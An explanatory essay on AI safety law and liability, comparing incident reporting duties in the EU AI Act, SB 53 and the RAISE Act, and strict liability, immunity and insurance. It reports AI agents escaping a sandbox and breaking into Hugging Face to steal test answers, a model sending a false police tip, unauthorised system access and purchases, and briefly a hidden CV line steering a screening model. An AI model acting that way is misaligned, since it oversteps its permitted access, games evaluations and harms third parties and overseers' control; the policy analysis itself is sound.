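The lawsuits against OpenAI began only after its agents had broken into another company. Regulators try to act earlier by requiring companies to secure their systems, assess risks, report incidents and let officials check their work. Four laws set many of these requirements for AI, although several of their main duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

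In the EU, the AI Act sorts AI systems and models by risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices generally. In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53.

| Law | Who has duties | Applies from | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
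|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
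| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same developers, if they operate in New York | 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

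Under the EU laws, the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million under the EU's AI Act, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. Both states reserve their main penalties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking those penalties.

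Lawmakers have moved several of these dates. The AI Act was due to cover high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The later dates in the table come from the trade association Leaseurope. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. New York's legislature originally wanted its law to take effect 90 days after enactment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the first version too vague and signed the amended one on 27 March 2026.

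### Securing the system

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave, whether by corrupting the training data or by feeding the model misleading input. The Act treats recruitment as high-risk, so from December 2027 this duty will cover systems that score CVs. A hidden line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate is one such misleading input. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security, so a system could comply without stopping every such line. The kitchen equipment wholesaler's assistant is probably not high-risk and would not be covered by Article 15, even though the same trick could cost the wholesaler a lot of money.

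Developers of models with systemic risk have a different duty, which is to protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering. This also matters to the public, because a thief who copied the model could run it without any safeguards.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more ordinary products. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell software with known exploitable flaws, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. An assistant that people install on their computers would usually qualify as a product, along with any online service it needs to work, but a website that people only visit would not. Volunteers who give software away are largely exempt, so a free project such as OpenClaw may not be covered. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would still have to deal with OpenClaw's flaws.

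These laws leave the details to technical standards. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, with 13 principles that run from designing a system to disposing of it. For the wholesaler's assistant, they would mean:

- giving the assistant only the permissions its work requires;
- keeping a list of its models, data and other components, and checking where they came from;
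- testing its security before employees use it;
- logging what it does and watching for unusual behaviour;
- deleting data and models securely at the end.

The ETSI baseline is voluntary. Companies that follow a standard the EU has officially recognised for the AI Act are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, but the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, to write those standards. A court could still use the baseline in a negligence case as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

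California and New York require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and then do what they have described, but neither state sets a security standard of its own.

### Assessing and publishing risks

Both states require a large developer to publish a document called a frontier AI framework. It explains how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

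The assessments cover only catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the fraud and extortion in providers' misuse reports falls far below those harm thresholds.

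A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. This makes the framework enforceable, but also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A vague promise like "We test safeguards appropriately" is much harder to break than a specific one like "four specialists attack every safeguard for three weeks". New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may discourage vague promises. Both states also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

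In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The results go mainly to the AI Office, not the public.

### Reporting incidents

The laws differ most in what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
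| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious actor exploits a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects the product's security | First warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

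There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after the developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

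A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does little about slow detection, and it gives developers that monitor their models poorly more time to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a two-month delay, but Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit like California's, because the limit would have started only in late September.

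The reports can also contain very little detail. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

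OpenAI apparently did not have to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to California. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute is less clear-cut than that. The fourth kind of incident, deception, does not require injury. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the three elements of the definition:

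1. The model must use deception against its developer to get around its controls. The agents escaped their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means without hiding anything.
2. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. That is arguably true here, since nobody had planned an attack on a real company.
3. The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

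They conclude that the break-in was arguably not reportable, but the third element may be closer to being met than they suggest. OpenAI's agents engaged in two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. Their conduct fell short of the definition only in scale. California could argue that a model that has done both once is more likely to do them again with worse results.

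Even if the law applied, a few sentences would have satisfied it. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July probably gave the state more information than the official form would have.

New York's law was not yet in force. It and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so a similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same argument.

The AI Act is more likely to apply. The theft of data and credentials could count as serious harm to property or as a breach of data protection law. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on the exemption.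 It would have a much stronger claim to the exemption if a future attack involved only unreleased models.

OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice for the AI Act, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. The Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for these models until 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in.

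OpenAI's reporting practice does not settle what the Act requires. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI may not have been required to file. But in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on a different incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

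The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began two months too late to apply, and it would have fallen on a company other than OpenAI. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages for OpenAI. If OpenAI had bought that service's software, and the same thing happened today, the software's maker might have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning about the attack. But the Act refers to flaws exploited by a "malicious actor", and lawyers could dispute whether that includes an agent that nobody told to attack.

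KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The victim of a break-in like this one may therefore have a clearer duty to disclose it than the company whose agents broke in.

### Submitting to inspection

The AI Office has the strongest powers to inspect developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask for access to the source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers.

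The AI Office began using these powers in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If the AI Office tries to fine either company, a court may have to decide what counts as testing before release.

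SB 53 creates no comparable power. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer that assessed this risk after a break-in would have to include that assessment, even if the break-in was not a critical safety incident. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to assessments can encourage companies to do fewer or less thorough assessments unless the law sets a minimum.

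California instead relies partly on employees to report problems. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation of the law, and developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the investigation. These reports can reveal problems that an inspector would not think to ask about, but only if an employee knows about them and is willing to come forward.

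New York will know somewhat more about the developers it regulates, because large developers must file a statement every two years with their owners and contact details. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers must also pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can write rules requiring further information after an incident. Arnold and Llerena consider such flexibility and investigative powers essential, because officials often learn which details they need only after something has gone wrong.

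### Washington demands immediate disclosure

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, according to Hoefer. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. On 9 October the White House's AI task force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It also said it would not tolerate delays, but it did not specify the consequences, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

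The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. A White House task force cannot create a duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Such a duty requires a law passed by Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make one. The government can pressure developers in other ways, including through investigations and its own purchases of AI. Eastland notes that President Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene when models get out of hand, but that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough.

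NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA soon published more precise guidance. It sets out voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator has set. An incident can count even if it harms no one outside the company, but not if an attacker mainly caused it, for example through prompt injection. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which could easily have become incidents. They advise companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that resist tampering, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

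The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition much better than any of the four laws' definitions. California could make part of the guidance binding. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow that document would then violate California law if it failed to meet those standards.

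### The bills in Congress

Congress has been slower. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The three main proposals as of early December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

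| Proposal | Approval | Inspection | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Government evaluations | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Government must approve an advanced model before release | Government evaluations | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government can block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Stronger state laws survive |
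| Anthropic's bill | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model | Evaluators need no licence | Overrides some of them, though Anthropic says it will rewrite this part |

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have changed course on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft, by two lawmakers who later sponsored the bill, that would have suspended state laws for three years. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they presented it as a national standard that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

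The July version also included independent audits and a duty to report serious safety incidents. Like the states' rules, it required reports of deception only when the deception occurred outside tests designed to elicit it. Congress could therefore repeat nationally the uncertainty that the break-in exposed in California.

Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an internal test. Evaluators working inside OpenAI, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, might have noticed the danger beforehand. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

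### What should companies have to report?

If Thallam is right that ordinary mistakes in test environments caused the laboratories' failures, the reporting regime he suggests to Congress would be especially useful, because companies that hear about such a mistake can quickly check for it themselves. An early report from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta might have warned the other two about problems at the testing contractor all three shared.

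Thallam also co-wrote the earlier *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a voluntary national hub to collect reports of AI failures and security breaches and share them with the government. Voluntary reporting is easier to start, but companies with the most to hide can stay silent. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI later illustrated.

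A reasonable objection to a low reporting threshold is that it would create too much work. If developers had 20,000 incidents in a year and each full report took 40 hours, they would need about 440 people working full time to write them, and the government would need many more staff to read them. One-hour notices would take only about eleven people to write. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach, in which companies send a brief notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the emergency, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

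A detailed report may also reveal unfixed flaws to anyone who gets hold of it. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests and publish only anonymous totals and summaries. But there are so few large developers that readers could often guess which company a summary was about. The exemption also doesn't stop a plaintiff from asking a court for the company's own copy, which Hoefer notes could be valuable evidence of what the company knew and when.

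Other industries have dealt with this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries and distinguishes reporting systems run by regulators from those run by agencies that do not regulate. American aviation has both. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could have a similar arrangement for near-misses. A break-in with a victim, like the one at Hugging Face, would remain subject to mandatory reporting and ordinary penalties.

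## Would strict liability, immunity or insurance work better?

Under negligence law, most victims of AI-assisted crime would recover little from the developer, and reporting duties would not compensate them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches to harm from AI agents: ordinary lawsuits (the stick), immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept audits or disclose information (the carrot), and a fund that pays victims whoever was at fault (the net). Strict liability would be harsher on companies than negligence law, because a company would pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care.

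The table applies these rules to the retailer that lost $3 million to a criminal who used a hosted model and was never found.

| Rule | What the retailer must show | What it would probably receive | What the developer gains by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and care would have prevented the loss | Little or nothing | No liability if its care was reasonable |
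| Strict liability | The model caused the loss | Compensation, if it can prove this and the law covers such losses | Fewer losses to pay for |
| Immunity | The developer had no valid certificate, and was negligent | Nothing from a certified developer | It keeps its certificate |
| No-fault fund | It suffered a kind of loss that the fund covers | A set payment, fairly quickly | Little, unless its contributions depend on its record |

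### Making careful companies pay

Strict liability spares victims the hardest part of a negligence claim, which is finding out what the developer's engineers knew and persuading a court what reasonable care means in an industry with few agreed standards. It can also put the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Haykel thinks this is often the developer, which controls the design, training data and safety measures, but uses the point to support a milder change. Under it, courts would presume that a developer was at fault if its agent departed from published best practice, unless the developer could prove otherwise.

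In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives, which stays dangerous however carefully people do it. The company hosting a model and the model's user would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, but exempt deployers and users. In the bill's findings, Tsalidis (2026) argues that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms, which have little ability to test the models.

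The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law covers whether a company did something carefully, but not whether it should have done it at all. A developer could run every known test, release a model whose behaviour nobody can predict, and owe nothing when it causes harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless, citing Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, who said in 1951 that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

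Strict liability would probably need new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

### When a criminal chose the harm

The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent attacks someone without being told to, because the victim could do little to prevent it and there is no criminal to blame. The case is weaker for misuse, since the model may have worked exactly as it should. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email more efficient, which helps someone distribute malware. General strict liability would make both developers pay, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept that.

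Strict liability might not help the retailer either. Under negligence law, it had to show that checks on customers would have prevented the break-in, and the chance of that was only 30%. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the criminal needed the model. But there was a 50% chance that the criminal would have got in without it, so the retailer's case would still fall just short of "more likely than not".

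Making developers pay for all misuse could also lead them to remove abilities that do more good than harm. Suppose a model's skill at finding flaws in code earns its developer $10 million a year and saves other people $30 million a year. Criminals use the same skill to cause $15 million of damage a year that no reasonable safeguard would prevent. The skill leaves society $25 million a year better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 million a year on it and so would switch it off.

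Weil and the economist Steven Shavell suggest that governments could subsidise activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy for AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could take the money and still save $5 million by removing the skill. The government would have to subsidise particular skills, which would take a lot of expertise.

Lawmakers could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Hacking is harder to classify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in simple code does not, and many models fall in between. Ramakrishnan argues that courts would have to draw the line by weighing risks and benefits, as negligence law already does.

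Ramakrishnan is more open to strict liability for clear malfunctions, since a model's outrageous behavior is itself strong evidence of carelessness. Such a rule could cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if it went beyond product liability, which applies only to products a company sells or distributes. The rule probably wouldn't cover the retailer's loss, unless a court decided that the model malfunctioned by acting on the criminal's story.

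### Open models, customers and competition

In the *Fortune* article *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back or see how people use it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would still be strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. Some developers would probably stop releasing their best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns of this chilling effect and lists California, New York and three smaller states as having sought to codify or expand developers'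 liability.

Other scholars see no reason to exempt open models. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares an exemption to the discredited idea that charities needn't pay for harm they cause. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

Choi is right that giving something away doesn't make it harmless. But a state court would struggle to collect damages from a developer in China, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Strict liability could therefore discourage American releases without much reducing what criminals can use.

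The effect on customers depends on how they and the developer divide the revenue. Suppose a software firm earns $20 million a year from a product built on a developer's model and pays the developer $1 million. If the product causes $2 million of harm a year and the developer has to pay for it, the developer loses money on this customer. It could raise its price, refuse to serve the firm, or launch a competing product to try to take the $20 million. Competing with the firm would leave fewer independent firms.

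Exempting deployers is also a problem because they make many of the decisions that matter for safety. The kitchen equipment wholesaler, for example, decides whether its assistant can pay a new bank account without a second approval. Because the institute's bill covers only catastrophic harm, it would have little effect on everyday decisions like this.

### Immunity in exchange for scrutiny

Haykel describes two legislative proposals from 2025 that would give developers legal protection. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general license private organisations to audit and certify developers. A certified developer would have a defence against claims in California for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals rely on the developers' AI, as long as the developers publish detailed documentation and aren't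 reckless or fraudulent. The professionals would be responsible for any mistakes.

Immunity could make developers more willing to tell auditors about problems, since the information would be less useful to people suing them. But Haykel notes that the certifying organisations would need paying clients and might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. Developers with the most to hide could decline to take part.

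Even a leading developer's safeguards can fail. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on groceries without permission, although OpenAI had built a safeguard to prevent such purchases. If the loss had been much larger, full immunity for OpenAI would have left the journalist to bear it.

Haykel suggests narrower forms of protection, such as a limit on damages. Another would bar lawsuits only by customers who had agreed to use a certified product, so strangers could still sue. This second form would suit misuse better, because the victims are usually strangers. Lawmakers should also match the protection to the depth of the audit. A few weeks of tests that can't detect deliberate concealment are a poor reason to take away a stranger's right to sue.

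### Paying victims without a trial

No-fault funds already exist for some other risks. The US vaccine injury programme, which the industry finances, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

If all developers paid into a fund, the retailer wouldn't need to know whose model the criminal had used. But the fund would still have to distinguish AI-assisted break-ins from ordinary ones, and that distinction will make less sense if most criminals use AI. Ramakrishnan questions whether a government scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI.

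A fund may also weaken prevention. If six developers share the costs equally and one of them causes $60 million in extra claims through carelessness, it pays only $10 million of that. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the others. Charging careless developers more would help, and so would recovering money from whoever was responsible, as the oil spill fund does. Haykel proposes starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorised payments by financial agents.

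### Would developers stop looking for dangers?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from doing the research society most needs from them. A company that tests its model and finds a danger creates evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew about it. Evidence of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. A company that cared only about money might therefore run fewer tests or avoid writing down what it found.

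Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but proof that the company knew its model could cause harm would still increase what it had to pay. Evidence of that harm would become even more costly to the company, because a victim might need nothing else to win. Liability can also reward developers for releasing a model's weights openly, which is riskier than hosting it, because no provider keeps a log and victims find it harder to trace an attack to the model. Ramakrishnan points out that in a negligence case, a court can at least hold the choice of a risky release against the developer.

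Negligence suits can also uncover information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, families would have less need to investigate such decisions, though the prospect of punitive damages would still give them a reason to.

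Courts already have ways to deal with companies that choose not to learn about their products' dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. This approach works when outside scientists understand the danger. With the newest AI models, the only people who could have found a danger may work for the developer, so a victim may be unable to show what the developer would have found by testing.

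Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add penalties for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had neglected to hire evaluators could be personally liable. A court could check whether a company had hired an evaluator much more easily than it could judge whether the company's own investigation was thorough enough.

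Such penalties would have to be large. Suppose a thorough investigation would add $6 million to a developer's expected legal costs, even after allowing for the accidents it would prevent. The developer pays the penalty for not investigating only if harm occurs and a victim traces it to the model, sues and wins. If the chance of this is 10%, the penalty must exceed $60 million to make the investigation worthwhile.

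Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough and concludes that regulators must be able to require investigations before harm occurs. He assumes that companies respond mainly to legal costs, but their recent behaviour does not entirely fit that assumption. For example, OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, although it must have known that lawyers would read it. It might, however, be less open about a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed.

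### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm.

Expected harm to the public: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

Expected loss to the developer: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

The developer faces only 2% of the risk it creates. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the chance of disaster would save the public $25 million but the developer only $500,000, so a developer interested only in profit wouldn't buy it.

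Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability, because a careful company may owe nothing after a disaster. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The first three columns are his, and the last two follow from them.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Programme cost plus expected damage | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
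|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Under negligence law, its choice depends on what it expects a court to consider reasonable. If the advanced programme is enough, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. If the court would demand the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's point is correct, but negligence law can't make a company spend more on safety than it stands to lose.

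Ramakrishnan warns that a company that has already caused a disaster could take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

Some developers are worth far more than $5 billion, but others are much smaller. Character.AI, which agreed to settle a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026, according to Kahn. People with later claims against a bankrupt company may receive only part of what it owes them.

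### What insurers can price

Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay for the risk of damage that exceeds its assets. If the law required the developer with $1 billion in assets to insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be at least $50 million a year. Halving the chance of disaster would then cut the premium by about $25 million, more than covering the $5 million safeguard. Victims would also have an insurer to compensate them.

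Insurance makes developers safer only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. The insurer could require an audit before insuring a company and charge more if its safeguards are weak. If it can't tell them apart, insurance could make developers less careful by protecting them from the cost of their mistakes.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Haykel notes that there is too little data on AI agents to do this, and suggests that a federal incident reporting programme could help collect it. Ramakrishnan adds that the possible misuses of a general-purpose model are so varied that a developer can't easily foresee or insure against them. New models also appear so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

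Losses that occur together are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million. But if every firm uses the same model and one flaw would affect them all, there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $10 billion at once. The expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve.

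By 2026 some insurers were avoiding the risk. W. R. Berkley had written an "absolute" AI exclusion for certain liability policies, and AIG and Great American had sought approval for similar exclusions, though AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. If the wholesaler had a policy with a broad exclusion and its assistant cancelled a courier's bookings, the wholesaler would have to pay the courier's claim itself.

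Other insurers sell dedicated AI policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla has offered AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London since 2025. Such policies are better suited to a faulty chatbot than to a $50 billion catastrophe. Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that no insurer could absorb the worst outcomes.

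American nuclear power offers one solution. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each large plant, and after a bigger accident they all contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total. The US has more than ninety reactors to share the cost, but only a handful of leading AI developers. If six developers split a $50 billion loss equally, each would owe more than $8 billion.

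Compulsory insurance would effectively ban the release of a model that no insurer would cover. Some people would welcome that, but others might ask the government to share the largest losses, as Congress agreed to do for terrorism insurance in 2002. This would move part of the risk to taxpayers.

### The argument in Washington

Several influential Americans want to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September 2026 that AI laboratories should be "liable for what they build and generate" and criticised them for seeking legal protection (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer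 protection and product liability law can do much of what new rules would do while Congress is deadlocked.

Existing law, however, offers little to victims such as the retailer. People who want liability to replace regulation would first have to strengthen liability, as Senators Hawley and Murphy are trying to do with their bill on AI agents.

Other supporters of liability don't think it is enough. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the AI researcher and writer Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects when people such as Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale use this to argue against regulation. The businessman Mark Cuban asked Sacks whom he would trust to write new laws for AI or work out how to apply the old ones.

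In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and that liability could no longer be the main way to deal with them.
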